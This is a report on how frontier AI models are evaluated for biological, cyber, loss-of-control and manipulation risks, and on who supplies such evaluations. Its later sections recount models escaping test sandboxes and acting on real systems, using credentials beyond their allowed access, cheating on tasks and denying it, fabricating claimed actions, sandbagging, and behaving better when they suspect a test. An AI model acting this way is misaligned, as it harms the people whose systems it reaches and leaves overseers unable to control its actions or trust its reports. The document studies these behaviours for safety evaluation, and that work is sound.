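In an agent task, the evaluator gives the model files, software and a goal, and the model must work out what matters. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, and that they let experts try far more designs than before. Agent tasks therefore help evaluators judge what skilled attackers could do with a model, whereas many question sets were written with beginners in mind.

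*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 tasks built from real records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, the agent received the records that existed when the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and chose one itself. Graders compared its plan with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting about 41 percent of the criteria. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus 35.

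A score of 41 percent is hard to interpret because it compares the agents' choices with one laboratory's decision, and another competent scientist might have chosen differently. The agents also ran only once per task. They read earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. The most useful finding for evaluators is that one-sentence hints showed the agents often had the necessary knowledge. An expert attacker could supply such hints, but a beginner probably couldn't, so the model may be more dangerous in expert hands than its unaided score suggests.

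LabBench measures ordinary scientific skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* does too, introducing 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Such tests are safe to publish, and a very poor score is reassuring, since a model that can't interpret a routine experiment is unlikely to guide a dangerous one. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, so evaluators then need tasks closer to the threat, which are harder to build and which they usually keep secret.

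### Trials with and without a model

Unlike the other two kinds of test, an uplift trial measures what people do with a model's answers. It compares people who can use the model with people who can use only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, run on computers with eight sets of questions and agent tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience each worked in one condition. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without. With models, they also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

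The experts had at most half an hour per question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have tried harder when they had a model. More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. An evaluator who tests only human-model teams may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

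The effect was much smaller in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and the people who judged success did not know which participants had used a model.

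Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the data, the researchers chose to pool the tasks, and they estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

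The headline result is easy to overstate because so few people finished. The trial was compatible with anything from a large reduction in the chance of completion to a rise of more than 2.6 times. If Castell's threshold were a doubling of a beginner's chance of success, this trial couldn't show that the models were below it. A standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level would need about 280 people per group to detect a rise from 6 to 12 percent four times in five. The only comparable laboratory studies are far smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, describes a pilot among Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done such work.

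*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on reading the Active Site result as evidence that hands-on skill was the main barrier and that no chatbot could remove it. The paper draws on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, a step that needed only a computer. The original study credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

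That is an upper estimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, so the study, though good evidence about mid-2025 models, is poor evidence about those on sale in December 2026.

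Laboratory trials take so long that their results tend to be out of date. Eight weeks of practical work, not counting recruitment and data analysis, is twice the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations. A developer about to release a model will usually have question scores for the new model and, at best, a laboratory trial of an old one. None of these trials covers chemistry, where there is even less evidence.

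Developers can combine these methods so that each covers weaknesses in the others. The report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model of April 2026, includes work by expert red teams (people who try to make a model help with harm), two uplift trials and separate automated tests for each of the two thresholds. A buyer should expect a similar mix for a frontier model and be suspicious of a report that finds no problems but relies on one question set. The published version will contain less detail because evaluators withhold test content that could help an attacker.

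### Capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks

Cyber evaluations avoid some of these difficulties because a computer can check the result. In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a short piece of text in a deliberately flawed program or system. A model that returns the text must have found and used the flaw. On the hardest tasks of this type, UK AISI measured an average success rate of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. In under 11 minutes, GPT-5.5 solved one problem that might take a human expert 12 hours.

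These tasks each test one skill, but a real intruder must find a way in, move between machines and recover from mistakes. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services, to measure whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The simpler ranges have weaknesses planted in a chain. A score might be the number of steps the model completes, which shows progress even if it never reaches the end.

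Models have been outgrowing both kinds of test. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. It measured length by how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

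### Zero Energy

The institute responded with harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

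*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
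| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models also did original security research, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. They tested hypotheses and built their own tools.

The test conditions made the task easier in several ways, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders. A technical conflict had forced the institute to disable one of the Windows security features. A setup error also let the models reach protected services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most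 real organisations use.

Other conditions may have made the result too low. The institute thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The token budget probably affected the result more than any of these. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million the institute allowed for its February estimate. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but a model that needs tens of millions of tokens to succeed would look harmless under the old limit. Evaluators should not impose such a limit, because an attacker with $168 to spend doesn't face one.

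### What a score implies about real attacks

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attacks on one network, Zero Energy. On that evidence alone, its true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. More runs would make that estimate more precise, but evaluators would learn almost nothing about how the model would do against a hospital's or a power company's network. One run on each of ten different networks would be a better guide, though at five months per network, few evaluators would have the time.

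The path from this score to a real break-in has several more steps:

chance of a breach = chance the model cooperates × chance of initial access × chance it takes over the network × chance nobody stops it

Zero Energy mainly measured the third term. The institute set the first to one by removing the safeguards, provided much of the second, and left out the human defenders who would reduce the fourth. If the four terms at a real company were 10, 20, 50 and 20 percent, the chance of a breach would be 0.2 percent, even though the model would take over the network half the time it got in.

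A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. At $168 each, 500 attempts would cost $84,000, or less in practice because many would fail early. That might appeal to a criminal who expects a ransom of millions. But hundreds of attempts would also give defenders and the model's developer many chances to notice. The price of an attempt and the chance of detection matter as much as the success rate, and tests on a cyber range without defenders can't measure the chance of detection.

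The first term is also hard to estimate. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent can't simply be entered in the formula, because an attack that takes 15 hours may need many forbidden requests, which makes success harder, but an attacker who finds one trick that works can often reuse it. Safeguards also offer no protection if someone steals the model, or if a developer later publishes an equally capable one for anyone to download and modify.

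Two evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports a perfect average score for the model in two categories of short tasks and 52 percent in a third, on evading detection. Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra beat a hardened network, Zero Energy, every time it finished. Both may be right, because Zero Energy lacked defences that a fully hardened target would have and gave the model a better start. Still, a buyer who read only one report would judge the danger differently depending on which one it was.

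Under OpenAI's safety framework, one way a model can reach "Critical" cyber capability is by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, so the rating depends heavily on what counts as "hardened". After preliminary tests, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out this capability for Astra, a cautious position that shifts the burden of proof onto those who want weaker safeguards. UK AISI considers that the Zero Energy result supports the "Critical" rating for both models. That is reasonable because the models worked out their own route, although the absence of defenders leaves some doubt about how hardened the target was. The result is much weaker evidence that either model could break into any well-defended company.

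### When tests reached real systems

In a realistic cyber test, a highly capable model without safeguards is told to break into something. In 2026, several such tests reached unrelated computers.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. These models hadn't needed to break out of a test environment. Forkast identifies the testing partner as Irregular and reports that the instructions described a sealed simulation, but a configuration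 error had left the machines connected to the internet.

The three incidents occurred in six runs, about one in 23,500, but this was an undercount. Anthropic had searched the records with an AI agent, which missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and a further scan revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic at first placed more of the blame on the test setup, but later judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found the missing runs only because it was about to share its records, which is a small argument for outside scrutiny.

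UK AISI also had an incident while comparing an old cyber range with a new one, a test that AISI says used seven models and 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this incident did not result from a misconfigured connection.

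Each failure needs a different remedy. Stronger isolation might have stopped OpenAI's models. For the Anthropic runs, someone needed to check from inside the test environment that it had no route out, rather than rely on either company's beliefs about the setup. UK AISI needed tighter limits on which systems its model could contact and someone ready to stop it. On 1 October, AISI published an update on making its environment more secure and said that work remained. Later that month, American agencies led by CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency issued voluntary guidance on securing such tests, their most detailed so far (Johnson 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

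Cutting off internet access entirely is the simplest protection, but it makes the test less realistic because real attackers can look up documentation and download tools. An evaluator can provide copies of these inside the sealed network, but this takes more preparation and a larger facility. For a small laboratory, that extra work and space may be the most expensive part of a cyber evaluation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so almost anyone could enter the market if runs were the main expense.

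## How models are tested for loss of control, manipulation and harm to society

Evaluators who test a model's help with weapons or hacking can assume a criminal intends the harm, so they only need to find out how useful the model would be. When they test for loss of control, they also have to ask what the model would do without being told. Evaluators haven't agreed on what to measure for manipulation and harm to society. The AI Office pays contractors to work on all of these risks, but it should expect less conclusive results on loss of control, manipulation and harm to society than on biology or cybersecurity.

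### What a model can do and what it tends to do

In the Code's safety chapter, the European Commission defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition names possible sources, including self-replication, deception, resistance to new goals and the autonomous creation of AI models. An appendix lists capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight, separately from "propensities", or tendencies, such as power-seeking, although many worrying behaviours involve both.

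| Behaviour | Question about capability | Question about tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Can the model copy itself to another machine when told to? | Does it do so unasked, in the middle of an ordinary job? |
| Deception | Can it keep a false story consistent when told to? | Does it admit that it failed at a task? |
| AI research | Can it finish a research project without help? | Does it work honestly on research that would restrict it? |

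Capability tests can rule out some routes to loss of control, but they can't show that a model will take the routes that remain. Suppose an evaluator tells Heron, a frontier model from the imaginary developer Castell, to copy itself, and it succeeds in nine attempts out of ten. Heron might still never copy itself without being told to, or it might do so whenever it gets the chance. Failure would be more informative, because if Heron really can't copy itself, it doesn't matter for now whether it would try.

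Evaluators are finding it harder to establish what models cannot do. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR said it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of what Anthropic had told it. METR (2026) was also uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but, drawing on its tests, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. As the tasks become too easy to show a model's limits, the evaluator's conclusion depends more on information from the company under test.

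A model's tendencies can also make a capability test unreliable. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, looks harmless when it isn't. The Code therefore requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, as part of elicitation. But an evaluator who wants to rely on a test showing that Heron lacks a capability first needs some reason to believe that Heron wasn't sandbagging.

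### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

To test a tendency, evaluators usually give the model an ordinary task and a chance to do something it shouldn't, then count how often it takes that chance. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic ran it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) deliberately weakened so that the model could get past its barriers, and recorded whether it used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security reported that month that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

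The improvement is large, but 3.1 percent is not negligible for a popular model. If one task in 10,000 offers a similar opportunity and customers run a million tasks a day, the model would get 100 opportunities a day and take about three of them, compared with 39 for Mythos 5. These figures don't show how serious the actions would be, and test scenarios are rarely a representative sample of what customers do.

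In July, UK AISI tested models for a milder tendency, cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. The models could have cheated because they misunderstood the rules, since a hacking exercise invites shortcuts. The denials are harder to explain that way, and they matter more for control because people who supervise agents often rely on the agents' own accounts of what they did.

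Some of the best evidence about how models tend to behave came from tests designed to measure something else. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's cyber incident were sustained and directed at real people, although the exercise wasn't designed to test whether agents would behave that way. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited incidents in cyber evaluations when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its planned alignment tests had supported the lower rating, so the incidents revealed something that those tests had missed or underweighted.

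### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider decline in how easily people can oversee models, of which this result is a part. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a careful person given an odd assignment might do the same. But it is a serious problem for any argument that the model will behave well in use because it behaved well in the test.

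That argument has a hidden premise, which is that nothing that affects the model's behaviour differs between the test and real use. If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, the premise is false. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₂ its rate in the rest. The evaluator observes

observed rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

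If the model rarely suspects a test during real work, the public faces a misbehaviour rate close to r₂, the rate when the model suspects nothing. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so r₁ is zero and r₂ equals the observed rate divided by (1 − s), where s is the share of test runs in which the model is suspicious. With an observed rate of 3.1 percent, r₂ could be as high as 5.4 percent if s is 43 percent, and as high as 78 percent if s is 96 percent. The 78 percent figure is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 3.1 and 96 percent come from different tests. Still, a low observed rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence of good behaviour in real use when the model suspects a test in nearly every run.

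The 43 percent figure comes from Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that it is the share of transcripts in which signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The share for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The 43 percent figure differs from UK AISI's partly because it counts something narrower. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on those choices. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

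Models from several companies can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. For a randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76 percent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Newer models did better in every commercial family, and all of the models tested have since been superseded. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to near American levels within a few months.

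### Better or worse behaviour under observation

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. An experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is consistent with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious way to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

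peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative, and chose the change of wording that had looked most telling in earlier tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a model whose rate of cheating falls by four-fifths because of one sentence doesn't have a single rate that an evaluator could report.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, such as meeting a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the true objective or a false one shifted the results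 substantially, in opposite directions.

These findings can be reconciled if a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a test measures. The line that peralice added told Fable that the benchmark measured behaviour, which revealed the test's objective as well as its existence. A model that guesses the objective correctly can do what the evaluator hopes to see, but one that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for instance, may push past a warning that it would respect in real use. Li and colleagues add that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Evaluators therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the observed rate.

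The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent could mean that Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave a sandbox, or that it is better at recognising when it is being watched. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, describes the fall as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests, which leaves both explanations open. Opus 5.5 offers some evidence for the first, because its escape rate was almost as low although Anthropic found less awareness of being watched in it. But that awareness was still high, at 36 percent, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

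### How evaluators respond

Models can tell tests from real use much better than chance. This weakens the argument that a model that always suspects a test will always behave as if it were in one, including at work. The argument has some merit, and Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage it to act as though the consequences may be real. But the argument is least reassuring in the situations that matter most, when an agent has clear evidence that the computers, money or people it is dealing with are real.

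Most evaluators instead try to make tests more like real work. After a new model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI paused its deployment there and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improvement on those tests went along with safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Most safety tests have not been checked against real use in this way. Another method is to take a real conversation, remove the end and let the model under test continue it. But Li and colleagues found that the earlier messages keep traces of the model that wrote them. These traces still affected how test-like the conversation seemed after the team replaced the last nine messages. Realism also has a drawback, as UK AISI's incident showed.

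Evaluators can also directly measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. They can run the same scenario with and without a statement of its purpose, as peralice did, or compare tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use over time. An outside laboratory can run the first kind of comparison with ordinary access, but it can compare tests with real use only if the developer shares records of what customers' agents do.

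Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is cheaper but misses a lot. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models, the largest with 49 billion parameters. In every one they could find an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. An evaluator who sees only the text might conclude that a model suspected nothing when it had in fact registered the difference. (Whether it acted on the difference is a further question, and frontier models are larger and talk about tests far more.)

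An evaluator could try to avoid the problem by counting only the runs in which Heron showed no suspicion, but if Heron is suspicious in 96 percent of 1,000 runs, only 40 remain. Even if Heron misbehaves in none of those 40, its true misbehaviour rate could be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 runs without misbehaviour. The 40 may also be scenarios in which Heron had little reason to suspect anything or to misbehave.

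A developer can rely less on behavioural tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely given how Anthropic trained them, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report's argument is better than one based on good behaviour alone, because it may still hold if one claim fails. But some of the claims could fail together, because a model that hides its abilities in tests undermines the first and, if it can also recognise monitoring, weakens the last.

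Monitoring is the main fallback when testing before release is inconclusive. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat audits before release, monitoring in use and investigation after incidents as one system of oversight, which they expected to erode without intervention. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since tracked that erosion in UK AISI's tests. They found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected.

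Finally, an evaluator can decline to reach a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested. If that happened to Castell, it might still have met its commitment under the Code, which requires outsiders to conduct evaluations but not to reach a conclusion. But Castell could hardly present the result as evidence that Heron is safe.

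### Persuasion experiments

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. For this risk, evaluators can observe the effect directly by recruiting people and seeing whether a model changes their minds. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign them either to a conversation with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group, and ask them to rate the statement again. The difference between the two groups is the model's effect.

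Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, including researchers at UK AISI, published one of the largest such studies in Science in December 2025. It involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and the choice of prompt increased it by up to 27 percent. Model size and tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points.

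A test of Heron as Castell sells it could therefore badly understate what a campaign could achieve after retraining it. The result also suggests that training compute, the EU's proxy for danger, predicts this risk poorly, since a smaller model with the right training may persuade better than a larger one without it.

A model that changes someone's mind about a tax by accurately explaining how the tax works has persuaded them without distorting anything, so it has not manipulated them. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That finding is closer to the Code's definition of manipulation than the shift in opinion is. It still leaves out much of the real risk, because paid participants agree to have the conversation, while a propagandist must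 get people's attention and compete with friends, newspapers and political opponents.

The experiments are also expensive to repeat for every model. If the change in people's ratings has a standard deviation of 20 points, an evaluator needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two models, and about 6,300 per group to detect a one-point difference. At £3 a person, detecting the one-point difference would cost about £38,000 in payments to participants alone.

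Simulation is cheaper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a covert influence operation in a simulated setting. Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training so the test would measure capability rather than willingness. The variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Separately, with its normal training, Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about influence operations less safely than Opus 5. Neither result shows whether the campaign would have convinced anyone, since no people took part.

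UK AISI also built a related test, RealityTest, which it released in June 2026. It tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks, in five languages and in both text and speech. This is relevant to the Code's concern about people who can't tell that they are being influenced, although a model that discloses that it is an AI can still mislead people about other things.

### Harm to society

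Sociotechnical risks arise both from a model and from how people and institutions use it. The Code's examples include the concentration of power and risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, economic security and democratic processes. Only part of the work that Technopolis Group leads for the AI Office, such as the evaluations on request, is laboratory-style testing. Much of the rest is risk modelling and monitoring.

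Standard tests fit these risks poorly because most of them score a model's answers to questions. Opus 5.5's system card, for example, reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor and scored slightly lower on election integrity, though that difference was within the margin of error. Such results are useful for checking a product, but they can't show whether democratic debate gets better or worse when a hundred million people ask the same model political questions. That depends on who asks, what else they read and whether they believe the answers.

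Harms that develop slowly are also difficult to test for. If some users become dependent on a chatbot over two years, an evaluator with 20 business days will not see it happen. Even a survey after two years would need a comparison group of similar people who hadn't used a chatbot, and by then almost everybody may have used one. Monitoring after release can catch some slow harms, though only after they have begun, which is a good reason for the EU's contract to include it.

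Evaluators also have to choose between conflicting definitions of harm. Suppose an employer uses Heron to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, Heron approves 80 percent of the qualified applicants and wrongly approves 10 percent of the unqualified ones. By one measure this is fair, because equally qualified people are treated the same, but approvals are less reliable for the second group. Of the 45 people Heron approves from the first group, 89 percent are qualified, compared with 67 percent of the 24 it approves from the second. An employer who notices this may start to distrust approvals from the second group. Heron can't equalise both measures unless it makes no mistakes or the groups have the same share of qualified people. A more careful test would report both, but deciding which one matters would still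 be a legal and political choice that a testing laboratory has no special authority to make.

Testing the finished product helps with some of this. Singapore's institute, in advice that AISI summarised in 2026, recommends that evaluators of whole AI systems build realistic environments, use representative data, and combine automatic scoring with human judgement. A test of a recruitment tool built on Heron would reveal far more about discrimination in hiring than a test of Heron alone. But the AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to the model, and Castell may not know what its customers have built.

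The legal definition also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weak models and even spreadsheets can produce discriminatory results, so a contractor who finds bias in Heron would have to show that Heron's greater ability makes the harm different or worse, perhaps because employers now trust it with decisions that they never gave to earlier software. To show this, the contractor would need evidence about employers, which no benchmark of Heron provides.

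## Who supplies evaluations and whether supply meets demand

Few organisations can run the tests that the EU's Code of Practice calls for, and most of them specialise in one or two risks. By a simple count, a couple of dozen people could do a year's outside testing for the whole European market. The real need is larger because a virologist can't run cybersecurity tests, and developers don't space out their launches to suit evaluators.

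### Non-profits

METR studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their most advanced agents. It lists 27 technical staff and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. These companies give METR free use of their models, but donors pay most of its costs. A small part of its income comes from advising the AI Office on how to assess loss of control.

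Transluce builds software that helps evaluators find strange behaviour in large numbers of agent transcripts, and also tests models itself. Before OpenAI released o3, Transluce found that the model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken. In a fundraising appeal, Transluce sought $11 million for the year and put earned revenue at about 20 percent of its funding. More than 25 organisations had used its main tool, Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and government evaluators.

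FAR.AI leads the AI Office's CBRN contract and also does research outside it. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes funding commitments made during 2025 and a plan to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year. The money also pays for fellowships and workshops, so it is a poor measure of FAR.AI's testing budget.

SecureBio, which specialises in biology, says Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in model reports or risk frameworks. Some of the five may not be paying clients, since a developer can run another organisation's benchmark itself. Epoch AI, which also builds benchmarks, is more open about its customers. It gets most of its money from grants and donations but has contracts with Google and the British government, among others.

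METR, Transluce, FAR.AI and SecureBio work for the AI Office, and each has also tested developers' models or supplied tests for them. The Commission and the companies it supervises therefore draw on the same small group of specialists.

### Companies and universities

Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models scheme (secretly pursue aims their developers didn't intend), changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation in January 2026. A public benefit corporation can take investors' money but has a stated public purpose. Apollo said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to serve at scale as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026).

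Apollo raised money from investors to build products, however, starting with software that monitors coding agents for the companies that use them. According to *Apollo Update May 2026*, evaluations had become the second priority of its scheming research, behind work on whether future models will scheme at all. Apollo still tests frontier models and is still hiring people to do it. But investors will usually prefer products, because a product can sell to thousands of companies, while evaluations of frontier models have perhaps a dozen buyers.

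Other companies specialise more narrowly, such as Irregular in cybersecurity and Equistamp in evaluation software. Private companies rarely publish what they earn from evaluations, so outsiders cannot work out their market share.

Universities mostly supply tests and trained people. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, also leads a research group at Berkeley and designed MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Academics also work on the AI Office's sociotechnical contract. University groups are less suited to testing a model just before launch. A confidential four-week job that starts whenever a company finishes training a model is hard to fit around teaching terms, and even harder to fit into grants that researchers applied for a year earlier.

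### The Accenture practice

The largest sums come from the consultancy Accenture and the developer Anthropic. Each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty, the London company that UK AISI hired in 2024 and that is now Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, carry out alignment assessments, and place evaluators inside Anthropic.

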